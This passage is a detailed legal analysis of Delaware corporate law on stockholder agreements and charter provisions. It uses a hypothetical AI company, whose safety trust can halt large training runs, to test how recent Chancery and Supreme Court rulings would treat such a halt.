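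Suppose Example AI's charter repeats the first sentence of section 141(a) and adds that the board may approve training runs of any size. Neither provision defeats the halt agreement, because both only give the board power. The agreement would fail if the charter denied the company the power to make contracts that limit training. A charter that obliged the company to train a new model every year would be a harder case, because the protective sentence covers provisions that authorise or empower, and an opponent could fairly argue that a duty to train goes beyond that.

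The comparison with a hypothetical charter matters more in the long run because it holds the contract to the same legal limits as a charter. The founders cannot avoid a mandatory rule of Delaware law by moving a term from the charter to the contract. For example, the trust might ask for a secrecy clause that stops Example AI from showing any stockholder its records of training runs. Since even a charter cannot remove a stockholder's right to inspect the books, the clause would presumably be unenforceable wherever it blocked a proper inspection. The halt itself could stand, because the proviso makes a term unenforceable only "to the extent" of the conflict.

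The proviso may therefore leave open the argument that the fund in the Moelis appeal failed to make. An opponent who showed that the halt broke a mandatory rule that no charter could displace would defeat both the contract and the charter term.

### The exception for courts and arbitration

A contract can do more than a charter in one respect. Section 115 of the DGCL allows a charter to require stockholders to bring internal corporate claims, such as claims that a director breached a duty, only in Delaware's courts, but does not allow it to keep those claims out of them. The proviso excludes section 115 from the comparison, so a stockholder agreement can send such claims to another state or to private arbitrators.

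Before 2024, lower courts concluded that an ordinary contract could not decide where to hear claims about directors' fiduciary duties, because the Delaware Supreme Court had reasoned in Parfi (2002) that directors owe those duties whether or not a contract exists. In Masimo, Cook held that section 122(18) overrides those decisions for stockholder agreements. He relied on the section's exclusion of section 115 and its opening reference to section 141(a), which Delaware courts treat as the foundation of directors' duties. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026) calls the ruling a decision of first impression, meaning that no earlier court had settled the point.

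The ruling decided only where the parties would litigate. According to the Mondaq note on the case, California courts will hear Masimo's claim that the agreement resulted from self-dealing, and they will apply Delaware's law of fiduciary duty.

Example AI and the trust could use the exception to send disputes about the halt to three arbitrators with technical knowledge, who might be better than a judge at deciding whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations. But arbitration would hide the dispute from the public, and a trust that hopes to pressure the company may want an open courtroom. Stockholders who signed nothing might still be able to sue in Delaware. Cook quotes the synopsis of a 2025 bill, which describes the freedom to choose another forum as covering an agreement "signed by the stockholder against whom the provision is to be enforced". In Mayya, he did not need to decide whether such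 a clause could bind a stockholder who had not signed.

### What the synopsis leaves in place

The synopsis lists several parts of Delaware law that the legislature did not mean to change, including the rule that these contracts bind the corporation and not its directors. Section 122(18) does not authorise a contract that makes the directors parties or penalises them for disobeying it. Such contracts remain subject to older law, including the Abercrombie test. If Example AI breaks the halt, the trust has a claim against the company, but the section would not authorise a clause that fined each director who voted for the forbidden run.

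The directors must also comply with their fiduciary duties when they decide to make the contract and when they decide whether to perform or break it. Courts can still set a contract aside, for instance when the other party knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. According to the synopsis, even a claim for damages may be open to this kind of review if making or performing the contract breached the directors' duties.

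If the trust sends a notice in 2031 and Example AI's directors conclude that the halt will bankrupt the company, their duties may lead them to break the contract and pay whatever the breach costs, but the contract would still exist. *Special Committee of Iridium Industries, Inc. v. Sassouni* (Cook, 2026), a dispute over another company, quotes an earlier opinion for the rule that fiduciary status does not give fiduciaries "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts". The halt is most vulnerable if the directors breached their duties by signing it, so Example AI's board should record why it thought the agreement would benefit the company, for example by attracting investors or reducing the risk of an expensive accident.

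The third area is delegation. Under section 122(5), amended in the same act, a contract that empowers an officer or agent to act for the corporation remains subject to section 141(a) where that section applies. Zeberkiewicz takes this to mean a board cannot hand its fundamental functions to an agent unless the charter allows it. Example AI should therefore avoid making the trust its agent with authority to order its engineers to stop. A right to refuse consent is safer because the trust then never acts on the company's behalf.

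The synopsis has limited weight when the statute is clear. In Masimo, one of its phrases might have supported a narrower reading of the forum exception, but Cook declined to let it override the text. This could matter for fiduciary duties, which section 122(18) never mentions. A trust defending a halt might argue that the words "Notwithstanding § 141(a)" also displace the duties that courts derive from that section. The argument looks weak because Cook used those words only to decide which court would hear a fiduciary claim, and because the synopsis expressly preserves the duties where the text is silent.

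### A trust with one share

Suppose Example AI sells the safety trust a single share, and the two sign the prohibition on the same day. The trust is then a stockholder, or at least a prospective one, and section 122(18) does not require it to hold more stock. If the company also receives payment or a useful promise, most of the agreement's problems under the merits opinion disappear. It no longer matters that the halt governs the company rather than protecting a commercial bargain, or that it substantially limits the directors.

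An opponent's best remaining argument rests on the phrase "in its or their capacity as such." The opponent could say that the trust signed as a safety monitor and bought the share only to come within the section. The trust would have one vote and almost no money at stake, and it would want the halt to protect the public. Kiani, by contrast, controlled Masimo, and his agreement protected him against changes in the board.

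The trust has a reasonable answer. Section 122(18) has no test of motive, and it covers prospective stockholders, so someone can buy stock as part of the same deal. According to Bloomberg Law's summary of Masimo, signing partly as a stockholder is also enough. But no court in these cases considered a holder of one share. The trust can cheaply make its position safer by buying a larger stake and having the agreement state that it signs as a stockholder and explain how the halt protects the value of its shares.

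A larger stake also protects against losing stockholder status if the company combines many shares into one and pays cash for the leftover fractions, which could leave a holder of one share with none. The section applies when a company makes a contract with a stockholder, but it does not address what happens if that stockholder later stops holding shares. The halt agreement should state that it continues regardless.

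### A regulator or a rival with no shares

A regulator that owns no stock and has no plan to buy any cannot use section 122(18). Its contract with Example AI would rest on section 122(13), the general power to make contracts. According to the synopsis, corporations may keep using that power for the same kinds of terms when the other party is not contracting as a stockholder. But section 122(13) does not begin with "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", so a court could still ask whether the contract is a governance arrangement and whether it restricts the directors too much.

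If a regulator drops an enforcement case in return for the halt, Example AI gets something valuable, which favors the contract's validity. But the regulator would want a court order rather than damages, and would probably want the halt to last indefinitely, both of which weigh against validity. The result is hard to predict under the factors Laster used in the merits opinion. A regulator with statutory power to order the halt would do better to use it, since its order would not depend on the DGCL.

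Example AI could also promise the trust, as its stockholder, that it will not start a large training run without the regulator's approval, because section 122(18) lets a corporation require the consent of "one or more persons or bodies". The regulator would then have a veto without owning a share or signing anything. But the company and the trust could remove the veto by agreeing to delete the clause, unless they had also promised the regulator not to.

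Suppose Example AI and a rival laboratory each promise to stop large training runs for as long as the other does. Neither owns shares in the other, so section 122(13) applies again. This contract looks more commercial than the one with the regulator. Each company gives up something it could sell and would lose money if the other cheated, so a claim for damages would make sense. The main danger comes from competition authorities, who are suspicious of rivals that agree to limit what they produce, and section 122 offers no defence against those authorities.

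The competitor might buy one share of Example AI to come within section 122(18). It would find it harder than the trust to show that it signed as a stockholder, because a halt at Example AI benefits the competitor's own business and may reduce the value of its share.

### Old contracts and pending lawsuits

Section 122(18) applies to contracts of any date, including those signed before it existed, but not to lawsuits that were complete or pending on 1 August 2024. Four cases show that whether the section applies depends on when the lawsuit was filed.

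| Case | Contract signed | Lawsuit filed | Does section 122(18) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moelis | April 2014 | March 2023 | No |
| Mayya v. Lee | December 2020 | March 2023 | No |
| Masimo v. Kiani | November 2015 | October 2024 | Yes |
| Iridium v. Sassouni | November 1998 | December 2025 | Yes |

In Mayya, founders and other minority stockholders of Alphonso accused LG's side of dismissing them and trying to shift profits to LG. The 2020 investment contracts required arbitration in New York. At a hearing in March 2026, the judge indicated that the plaintiffs might have trouble staying in court. Eight days later, the three remaining plaintiffs asked to withdraw, and Ashok Mayya, a stockholder who was not a party to the main stockholders' agreement, asked to replace them.

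On 27 July 2026, Cook refused to send the case to arbitration. The suit had been pending since March 2023, so the older law applied, and under that law Alphonso had no power to agree in advance to arbitrate fiduciary claims. The change of plaintiff made no difference because the act refers to pending actions, not to the people or claims in them. By that reasoning, the original plaintiffs could apparently also have stayed in court. LG's side could not enforce the arbitration clause, though Alphonso would have had the power to agree to it if the same suit had begun 17 months later.

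Iridium, decided nine days after Mayya, reached the opposite result. Two brothers, Jack and Eli Sassouni, founded a company and in 1998 signed a stockholder agreement with it that sent any dispute "arising out of or pertaining to" the company to arbitration in New York. Eli died in 2009, and his shares went into family trusts. By 2025, Jack was in conflict with the other two directors, who were his nephew and a new trustee. They appointed an interim finance chief over his objection, formed a special committee of the board and sued for a declaration that the appointment was valid.

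Jack invoked the 1998 agreement. The committee replied that it had never signed the agreement and that its members were suing as directors. Cook paused the case so that the arbitrators could decide whether they should hear the dispute. The complaint named the company as the plaintiff, and the company had signed the agreement. Cook wrote that a company's contracts still limit how it exercises its powers when its directors cause it to act.

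This helps anyone who wants a halt to outlast the people who agreed to it. In Quickturn, the court protected newly elected directors from a limit that their predecessors had imposed. In Iridium, two directors who joined the board 26 years after the agreement could not avoid it by pointing out that they had not signed it. A future board of Example AI that opposed the halt could not avoid it on that ground either. However, the committee in Iridium did not dispute that section 122(18) authorised the agreement, so Cook had no reason to examine the point, which weakens the precedent.

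These rulings also give little guidance on the core question for a halt agreement, which is whether a company must obey a contract that forbids part of its business. Masimo, Mayya and Iridium all concern where parties must resolve a dispute, and the court did not decide that question in any of them. A lawyers' note on Mondaq about Mayya and Iridium also focuses on arbitration, advising companies to draft broad arbitration clauses and check that their agreements meet the section's conditions.

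### The dispute over enactment

Like most amendments to the DGCL, the bill began as a recommendation from the Corporation Law Section of the Delaware State Bar Association. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Governor Signs Corporate Law Amendments Into Law* (2024), legislators introduced it on 23 May 2024. The Senate passed it without dissent on 13 June, and the House passed it a week later by 34 votes to 7. The governor signed it on 17 July. Critics had won some changes before the bill was introduced, but opposition continued.

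Supporters argued that companies needed certainty. Investors had relied on stockholder agreements for years, and the merits opinion put many of those agreements in doubt. Smith and Pfingsten, in *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments*, quote a New York City Bar Association committee that wanted an end to the "disruptive uncertainty" over Delaware companies. Supporters could also cite Laster's remark in the merits opinion, quoted in the synopsis, that the wide use of stockholder agreements suggested that "greater statutory guidance may be beneficial".

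More than 50 law professors wrote to the legislature to oppose the bill, objecting that boards could "unilaterally contract away their powers without any shareholder input". They also warned that the exception to section 115 would let arbitrators decide fiduciary duty claims under another jurisdiction's law. Smith and Pfingsten report other complaints that the drafters had rushed, that the bill undermined Delaware's courts, and that legislators should have waited for the Supreme Court to review Moelis. Some critics thought the federal securities regulator might intervene.

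The supporters were largely right that waiting for the Moelis appeal would not have settled much. The appeal left the question under section 141(a) open, so a company signing a new agreement would still not have known whether it was lawful.

The professors were partly right about fiduciary claims. Masimo sent such claims out of Delaware, and Cook treats arbitration the same way. Their warning about foreign law is less convincing so far, because under the synopsis Delaware law governs a contract, whatever the contract states, where the usual choice-of-law rules require it.

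Their objection about stockholder input applies to Example AI. Its board could sign a halt agreement with the trust without asking the other stockholders, who might learn of it only when the trust first stopped a training run. The board and the trust could also cancel the agreement without asking them, unless its terms gave someone else a say.

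## How much of the board's power a charter can take away

Section 141(a) lets a charter take powers from the board, so a training halt in the charter does not need section 122(18). The main limit is section 102(b)(1), which bars charter terms that are "contrary to the laws of this State". The proviso in section 122(18) applies the same limit to stockholder agreements.

Section 102(b)(1) expressly allows charter terms that limit directors' powers, on the condition that they are not contrary to Delaware law. Any such limit departs from the DGCL's rule that the board runs the company, so the condition cannot mean that a charter must leave every DGCL rule as it is. The courts have therefore had to decide which rules a charter may change.

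### The test in Sterling and the warning in Jones Apparel

The Delaware Supreme Court held in Sterling v. Mayflower (1952) that a charter term may not violate a statute or a public policy that is established in earlier cases or "implicit in the General Corporation Law itself". In the Moelis appeal, the court held that a term meets the statutory part of this test if it doesn't conflict with a mandatory rule of Delaware law. For example, a charter may alter the quorum rule in section 141(b), which is only a default, but not a stockholder's right to inspect the books, which is mandatory.

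A training halt should pass that part of the test easily, because no section of the DGCL requires a company to train models or reserves the decision to the board by name. An opponent could more easily argue that the halt violates public policy, because the word "implicit" lets a judge infer a policy that the legislature never wrote down, for instance that a board must always be free to respond to a crisis.

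Vice Chancellor Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, considered an argument of this kind in Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe in 2004. As Laster describes the case, a charter term arguably conflicted with the board's statutory power to set a record date, which determines which stockholders may vote. Strine declined to strike the term down because he found no public policy against it. But he warned that "more serious intrusions on core director duties" could be invalid. He gave approving mergers and charter amendments as examples of core duties, but did not have to rule on either.

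Lawyers relied on the warning in 2009, when the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger advised Boeing on a stockholder proposal that would have let the board call a special meeting only with the support of 10% of the stockholders. The firm concluded that calling such a meeting was a "core" power and that Boeing could not adopt the restriction even by amending its charter. If a charter cannot stop a board from calling a meeting, one might well doubt that it can stop a board from running the company's main business.

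But the DGCL specifically gives the board a part in approving the mergers and charter amendments in these examples. The board's power to start a training run comes only from the general grant in section 141(a), which already lets the charter provide otherwise. On Strine's approach, a right for the safety trust to veto mergers would be more likely to be invalid than the halt, even if the halt cost Example AI far more money.

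Later decisions favour charter terms more strongly. In Salzberg (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court called section 102(b)(1) "broadly enabling" and treated the condition about Delaware law as its only limit. In Manti (2021), it said that Delaware's policy in favour of "private ordering" (letting companies and investors write their own rules) allows a charter to contain "virtually any provision that is related to the corporation's governance". These statements make it harder for a judge to find an unwritten policy against a halt. But the merits opinion still cited Strine's warning in 2024 as a reason why some limits on a board might fail even in a charter.

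### Dollens v. Goosehead

Laster returned to the subject on 30 June 2026 in Dollens v. Goosehead, the fullest discussion so far of what the Moelis appeal means for charters. Mark and Robyn Jones founded an insurance business in 2003 and took it public in April 2018 as Goosehead Insurance. A stockholder agreement gave them and the other original owners several controls for as long as they held at least 10% of the common stock. The board needed their approval for mergers and large asset deals, share issues above $50 million, charter and bylaw amendments, new lines of business, changes to the board's size, and decisions about senior officers. The original owners could also name the candidates for a majority of board seats and choose the chair.

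Unlike the founder of Moelis, the Goosehead owners held shares with only one vote each. They later sold enough shares to lose their majority, but the agreement preserved their control. In September 2022 the company appointed the founders' 30-year-old son as chief financial officer. The public shares fell by more than 21% in a day, losing over $243 million in market value. Mickey Dollens, a public shareholder, sued for a declaration that the controls violated section 141(a) and were void.

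The parties settled. The original owners kept most of their vetoes but accepted a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets the board act without their approval when it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it to. The board must normally give the owners notice and a hearing first. Laster pointed out that the owners could still challenge the reasonableness of the board's determination in court, so the directors had less freedom than section 141(a) would ordinarily give them.

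When the parties asked him to approve the settlement in February 2024, Laster worried that he would be approving void terms, which no court has the power to do. The case was on hold during the Moelis appeal. Under the Supreme Court's test, Goosehead's terms were void only if the company had no lawful means of adopting them, so Laster had to decide whether its charter could have contained them. He concluded that it could and approved the settlement.

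His label for the test, "hypothetical legal significance", plays on an older Delaware doctrine called independent legal significance, under which a company that follows one section of the DGCL need not satisfy another section that leads to the same result. In the 1930s, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not use a charter amendment to cancel dividends already owed on preferred stock, but in 1940 it let a company do much the same thing through a merger. The Moelis test instead gives some protection to a company that used the wrong method, if a permitted one existed.

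The option of putting such terms in the charter is what matters for a charter halt. Laster reasoned that if a contract term is merely voidable because a charter could have contained it, then the same term in a charter breaks no mandatory rule and offends no public policy. Because the Moelis terms were very broad, he treated the ruling on appeal as a guide to how much a charter may do, and he concluded that the ruling had removed four objections.

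In the merits opinion, Laster considered all 18 Moelis requirements together and wrote that under them "the Board is not really a board". The Supreme Court instead agreed with the company that "each" term could have gone into the charter. Laster infers from this that a court need not consider the terms' combined effect. If he is right, an opponent of Example AI's halt could not defeat it by pointing out that the trust also had a say over mergers and new share issues.

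The West Palm Beach fund had also objected to the level of detail, arguing that a charter may require someone's consent to major corporate actions but may not "invade a board's deliberative process". The Moelis list included even changes in the company's tax year, and nothing in the appeal suggests that this was a problem. Naming particular sizes of training run or particular safety tests would not weaken a halt.

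The fund's argument about core duties rested on Jones Apparel and the advice to Boeing. The Moelis requirements included vetoes over mergers and charter amendments, the two subjects Strine had mentioned, and the Supreme Court still found that a charter could have contained those requirements. Laster reads this as implicitly rejecting the idea that there are some board powers a charter cannot take away.

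The last objection concerned the order of steps the DGCL requires. To amend a charter, the board must resolve that the change is advisable before the stockholders can vote. A pre-approval requirement means someone else must approve before the board acts. The merits opinion called the law "unclear" on whether even a charter could require that, but Laster now thinks the appeal has removed the concern. The DGCL sets no such order for training a model, so the objection matters to Example AI only if the trust must approve mergers or charter amendments before the board considers them.

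### How far the appeal supports Laster's reading

Goosehead is one trial judge's opinion, so other Chancery judges may disagree with it and the Supreme Court may reject it. Both sides wanted the settlement approved and nobody objected, so no lawyer had a reason to argue that the Moelis appeal was narrower than Laster thought. Laster is also cautious, writing that the appeal "suggests" there are no core areas and calling other points its "logical implication".

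The appeal decided only whether the Moelis terms were void, and Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the court did not reach the merits. This weakens Laster's reading somewhat, but the court was ruling on a contract that Moelis & Company had actually signed, and to call its terms voidable, it had to conclude that the company had some lawful way to adopt them. A later court could not easily dismiss that conclusion as an aside.

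The way the court took the step is a better reason for doubt. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, the fund failed to identify any Delaware law that would have kept the terms out of a charter. Another challenger might identify one. Laster answers that whether a term is void is a question of law, with no evidence to produce, so a challenger's burden is to make persuasive arguments. The fund did make arguments about core duties, and the court did not accept them, which supports Laster fairly well. His view of combined effect has weaker support because it depends heavily on the word "each" in a sentence where the court agrees with the company's brief.

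On appeal, however, the Supreme Court included acts "contrary to basic principles of fiduciary law" among those that are void. Someone attacking a halt could use that phrase to argue that a term forcing directors to ruin their company is void in any document. Laster argues elsewhere in his opinion that even a disloyal act is only voidable, because directors' disloyalty does not put an act beyond the company's power. His argument is a reason not to take the phrase too literally, but the Supreme Court has not withdrawn it.

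Lawyers also disagree about how widely the test applies. Laster treats it as a general rule for all corporate acts and calls the appeal the most significant decision on voidness since 1930. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a blog post from the day after the ruling, says in its title that the case ended with "a whimper". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* says that the Supreme Court stated without qualification in an earlier case, Kellner, that an invalid bylaw is void from the start, and that the Moelis appeal may have been meant to leave that rule unchanged. Lipton, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*, found the court's reasoning "unsatisfying" because it did not distinguish between the documents that can create a veto. None of this directly threatens a term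 that is actually in a charter, but Laster's broad account of the appeal is not the only one.

Even Moelis & Company, which won the case, claimed less for charters than Laster does. In its *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2024), the company accepted that a term that satisfied section 141(a) because it was in the charter could still be challenged for overriding a mandatory part of the DGCL. It added that later as-applied challenges could allege a statutory violation as well as a breach of fiduciary duty.

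Example AI's halt could be valid even if parts of Laster's reading are wrong. It is one restriction, so concerns about combined effect matter little, and it does not interfere with any procedure in the DGCL. The Moelis list also included closely comparable restrictions, such as the founder's veto over the annual budget and business plan and over any new line of business that required more than $20 million. A person who can reject the whole budget can prevent much more than large training runs. If a charter could have contained the budget veto, it can very probably contain the halt, and a facial challenge should fail. The outcome of an as-applied challenge, brought when the halt is about to bankrupt the company, is much harder to predict.

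### Directors who believe the halt is a mistake

The founders could write the halt into the charter as a flat prohibition, a consent right for the safety trust, or a transfer of the decision to the trust.

| Form | Charter wording | Who decides whether a run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | The Corporation shall not start or continue any training run of more than 10^26 operations for 90 days after one of its models gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. | Nobody, during the 90 days |
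| Consent right | The Corporation shall not start any training run of more than 10^26 operations without the prior written consent of the Safety Trust. | The board, if the trust consents |
| Transfer | The Safety Trust, in place of the board of directors, shall decide whether the Corporation starts, continues or stops any training run of more than 10^26 operations. | The trust |

The founders' original sentence bars large runs while the trust's notice is in effect. For this analysis, it belongs with the consent right because both let the trust block a run but not order one.

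Example AI might have spent $300 million preparing a large training run when the halt blocks it, and all five directors might believe the delay will badly hurt the stockholders. If the halt were only in a contract, their fiduciary duties might lead them to break it and pay damages. If it is in the charter, they should be able to obey it, and Laster gives two reasons for thinking so.

The more practical reason is that a limit on a board has no effect while the directors agree with it. The Moelis terms could matter only when the directors, acting in good faith, wanted to do something Partner Holdings opposed. When the Supreme Court held that a charter could contain those terms, it must have accepted that directors could comply with them even when they disagreed.

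Laster also concludes that a charter can adjust directors' fiduciary duties, which he calls fiduciary tailoring. The Moelis agreement required the board to recommend the founder's candidates to stockholders, and he had found in the merits opinion that this could stop directors from giving honest advice. Yet the Supreme Court held that the charter could have imposed the same requirement. Laster saw tailoring as the only way to "square this circle". He reasons that directors owe duties because section 141(a) gives them power over the company, so a charter that reduces their power also reduces the duties that come with it.

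AFSCME lost a similar argument in 2008, but that case concerned a bylaw, and Jacobs expressly distinguished charter amendments. A charter can limit the board's power in ways the bylaw could not because section 141(a) makes that power subject to the charter.

The directors' position is clearest under the flat prohibition. In the Moelis appeal, the Supreme Court listed "acts specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" among those beyond a company's power. For 90 days, Example AI has no power to carry out the run, so its directors cannot lawfully approve it, however good their reasons. Their duties still apply to everything else, including how to preserve the work already done, whether to raise money to survive the delay, and whether to ask the stockholders to change the charter. A director who thinks the halt is ruinous should propose its repeal.

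Under the consent right, the directors must obey a refusal for the same reason, but they still decide whether to seek consent and what information to give the trust. If they believe the run is good for the company, the duty of care presumably requires them to make a serious case for it. If they never asked for consent, they could not blame the charter for the lost opportunity.

A full transfer leaves the directors with no decision about whether large runs go ahead, so they can easily justify obeying when the trust orders a stop. The founders wanted someone who could stop training, but the wording in the table also lets the trust order a run to start. That is more awkward for the directors, because they would still control the company's money, staff and chips, and might be asked to pay for a run they thought reckless.

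### Whether the trust owes duties to stockholders

If the trust took on a director's duties, it would have to act for Example AI and its stockholders. It could not stop a profitable training run merely because the run endangered the public. It would also need to believe that stopping was good for the company, perhaps because an accident would lead to ruinous lawsuits. Trustees who joined to protect outsiders would want to know this in advance.

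The case for imposing such duties begins with the second sentence of section 141(a), under which whoever the charter names exercises the board's "powers and duties". Ernest Folk, the professor who led the 1967 revision of the DGCL, wrote in 1970 that people who receive directors' authority would seem to take on directors' liabilities too. Two Delaware lawyers, Alexander and Honaker, argued in 2008 that a charter can limit the board's power only by giving that power to "substitute fiduciaries", who accept the responsibilities that come with it. The fund cited these writings in the Moelis appeal, arguing that a charter could intrude on the board's core authority only if whoever received that authority also took on the duties.

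On their view, the flat prohibition would be the hardest of the three to defend, because it takes a power from the board and gives it to nobody, leaving no substitute fiduciary. A consent right would be valid only if the trust accepted duties to the stockholders. The transfer would be the safest.

The DGCL's text does not really support so strict a rule. Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit directors' powers without requiring that someone else receive them. It also allows a charter to limit the powers of the corporation itself, and no one can exercise as a fiduciary a power that the company lacks. Section 141(a) also suggests a less strict rule by providing that others shall exercise the board's powers "to such extent" as the charter states.

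In the Moelis appeal, the Supreme Court found that a charter could have contained all the disputed terms, and it did not make this depend on Partner Holdings accepting any duties. Laster reasonably concludes that the court did not adopt the fund's argument, which was that the terms would be invalid in a charter unless duties came with them. But a court can reject that argument and still hold, in another case, that someone who uses a charter power owes duties when using it. The appeal therefore helps the halt survive more than it helps the trustees avoid being sued.

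In Lehrman v. Cohen (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a related objection, that directors may not hand over their duty to manage the company. The court accepted this as a general principle but found no conflict where the "delegation of duty, if any" came from the stockholders through the charter instead of from the directors. The decision is strong authority that the founders may transfer training decisions to the trust. It is weaker support for giving the trust the power without the duties, since the court spoke of delegating a duty rather than a power. The words "if any" also suggest that a charter can affect the board without delegating anything, which is how the founders would describe the flat prohibition.

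Under the flat prohibition, the trust makes no decisions, so it should owe no duties. Even if the founders asked it to confirm that a model had gained unauthorised access, it would be reporting a fact, not managing the company.

The consent right is less certain, but the trust probably owes no fiduciary duties merely because it holds a veto. The trust cannot start a training run, hire an engineer or spend the company's money, and the directors still have to decide that a run is worth doing. An opponent would reply that refusing consent stops a run as firmly as any board vote. Delaware law also imposes fiduciary duties on a stockholder who controls a company, so the trust should not use its veto as leverage over unrelated matters, such as who becomes chief executive.

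The transfer probably gives the trust fiduciary duties, because the trust acts "in place of the board" and section 141(a) moves powers and duties together. Under section 102(b)(7), the charter could shield the trustees from some claims for damages, as it can shield directors. The founders could also try fiduciary tailoring, by requiring the trust to decide according to the risk to the public. Laster's reasoning supports this up to a point. But the Moelis terms let a stockholder protect its own interests, and a charter that requires a substitute for the board to put the public ahead of the stockholders would go considerably further.

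The flat prohibition is therefore the better choice for Example AI if the founders can describe the danger as a definite event. If the halt depends on someone's judgment, a consent right or a notice lets the trust make that judgment with less risk of turning the trustees into directors.

### What a charter cannot remove

A charter can tailor fiduciary duties only within limits, which the Moelis appeal did not define. It can relieve Example AI's directors of deciding whether a large run would benefit stockholders, but it cannot let them act in bad faith or for their own gain. Section 102(b)(7) reflects this limit by not letting a charter excuse directors from damages for breaching the duty of loyalty, acting in bad faith, knowingly breaking the law or taking an improper personal benefit. If a director secretly invested in a competitor and then gave the trust false reports so that it would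 refuse consent, the trust might be using its charter power properly, but the director would still be disloyal.

It is less clear whether a charter can limit the directors' duty to be honest with stockholders. Laster thinks a charter can alter the scope of the duty of disclosure, because otherwise a board could never be bound to recommend a candidate it opposed. But in the merits opinion he relied on earlier rulings that directors must be truthful when they communicate with stockholders, and the Supreme Court did not say that it was overruling them. The founders should not test this by requiring the board to tell investors that the halt is good for them, since the halt works just as well if the directors may say publicly that they dislike it.

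A charter also cannot remove some stockholder rights. Stockholders keep the right to inspect the books, elect directors regularly, and bring claims in Delaware's courts that a director breached a duty in applying the halt. The DGCL requires stockholder votes on charter amendments and most mergers, and no charter can make itself impossible to amend.

A stockholder could challenge how the trustees use the halt even if the halt itself is valid. Suppose a competitor paid the trustees to refuse consent for a training run that they knew to be safe. The court could set aside that refusal and leave the halt in place.

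## Writing the halt into the charter

Example AI can very probably put its halt in a charter, but the founders' one-sentence draft, which bars large training runs while the safety trust's notice is in effect, gives an opponent several ways to challenge it.

### Stating the rule in the charter itself

A lawyer might suggest a shorter charter term that leaves the details to a contract:

> The Corporation's training runs are subject to the Safety Agreement between the Corporation and the Safety Trust.

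With this wording, the company and the trust could keep the technical terms private and update them as the science changed. But the Court of Chancery gave no effect to similar wording that another company, N-able, relied on.

Two private equity firms, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, controlled the software company SolarWinds. In July 2021 SolarWinds spun off N-able by distributing N-able shares to its own stockholders. In preparation, the two firms had N-able sign a stockholder agreement. As long as they together held at least 30% of its stock, N-able needed their consent to sell itself, borrow more than $300 million, make an acquisition above $150 million, or hire or fire a chief executive. The agreement also let them name up to six of the eight directors.

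The firms left these terms out of the charter. But the charter's provisions on board size, filling vacancies and removing directors were "subject to" rights under the stockholder agreement. Brian Seavitt, who had bought N-able shares in May 2022, sued in March 2023. N-able replied that the words "subject to" brought the agreement into the charter, so its limits on the board satisfied section 141(a).

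Laster (2024) rejected that argument in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* on 25 July 2024. He found no earlier decision on whether a charter can incorporate a private contract by reference, adopting its terms merely by mentioning it, and concluded that a charter cannot do this.

He began with section 102(d), which lets charter terms depend on facts outside the charter, meaning things that happen, such as the safety trust sending a notice. A contract clause is a rule rather than a fact, and no section of the DGCL lets a charter depend on "provisions ascertainable" in another document.

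Incorporation by reference would also make charters less useful as public records. Federal securities law might require a listed company to publish its stockholder agreement, but a private company can usually keep one confidential. Its stockholders could ask to inspect the agreement, but they would first have to suspect that it existed, and then keep asking in case the parties had changed it.

If N-able's charter had incorporated the company's agreement with its two favoured investors, the parties could have amended the charter by amending the agreement, without the stockholder vote that section 242 of the DGCL requires. They had already amended the agreement once, five months after the spin-off, changing the terms on nominations and consent.

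Laster also compared a charter to a statute, because the state creates a corporation by issuing its charter. He reasoned that the legislature could not let private parties change a statute by rewriting their contract. N-able pointed out that Delaware's statute on limited liability companies defers to each company's private agreement. Laster answered that such an agreement never becomes part of the statute. The comparison is less persuasive than his other reasons, because the DGCL already lets boards and stockholders amend their charters without asking the legislature.

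Laster therefore treated the charter's references to the agreement as "nullities". N-able had three different rules on the size of its board. The charter let the two firms fix the number of directors while they held at least 40% of the stock, and Laster found that rule valid because it was in the charter. The agreement's rule was invalid, and so was the bylaws' rule, because it conflicted with the charter. Example AI can avoid this confusion by stating its halt in only one document.

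A term can be invalid even in the charter. N-able's charter let the two firms remove directors while holding as little as 30% of the votes. Laster struck that term down because section 141(k) of the DGCL requires a majority.

### References to outside facts

A charter can safely refer to some outside documents. N-able relied on Bumble, a case about a charter that gave ten votes per share to stockholders who were parties to a separate contract. Laster explained that the identity of those parties was a fact, and that the charter itself set out the consequences of that fact. He was also comfortable with bylaws that borrowed definitions from federal securities law, since private parties cannot rewrite a federal regulation.

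N-able had a better precedent in Bicoastal, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The terms of Bicoastal's preferred stock barred the company from buying back shares if that would violate any of its contracts. Laster distinguished the case because the term depended on a yes-or-no fact, whether a buyback would breach a contract.

Example AI could imitate Bicoastal by promising in its charter not to train "while doing so would breach the Safety Agreement". A court might well accept this, but the company and the trust could still weaken the halt by amending the agreement, so the charter would add little protection. The founders therefore have a practical reason to write the rule itself into the charter, even if the law would let them refer to the agreement instead.

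### What Seavitt is worth now

Laster decided Seavitt a week before section 122(18) took effect and noted that companies would no longer need this workaround. The ruling therefore matters less to an investor who only wants an enforceable contract. It still matters to Example AI's founders, because if the charter merely mentioned the safety agreement, they would have only a contract that its parties could cancel.

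The Moelis appeal changes the effect of some of Laster's other holdings in Seavitt, because any consent right that N-able's charter could have contained would now be only voidable. A company might argue that a faulty reference in a charter also becomes safe if nobody sues within three years. That argument seems weak, because a delay in suing preserves existing terms but does not add terms the charter never contained.

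The appeal concerned void and voidable contract terms, not whether a charter can borrow a contract's terms. When Laster cited Seavitt in his June 2026 Goosehead opinion, he marked two related rulings as reversed, but not Seavitt. But Seavitt remains one trial judge's decision on a new question.

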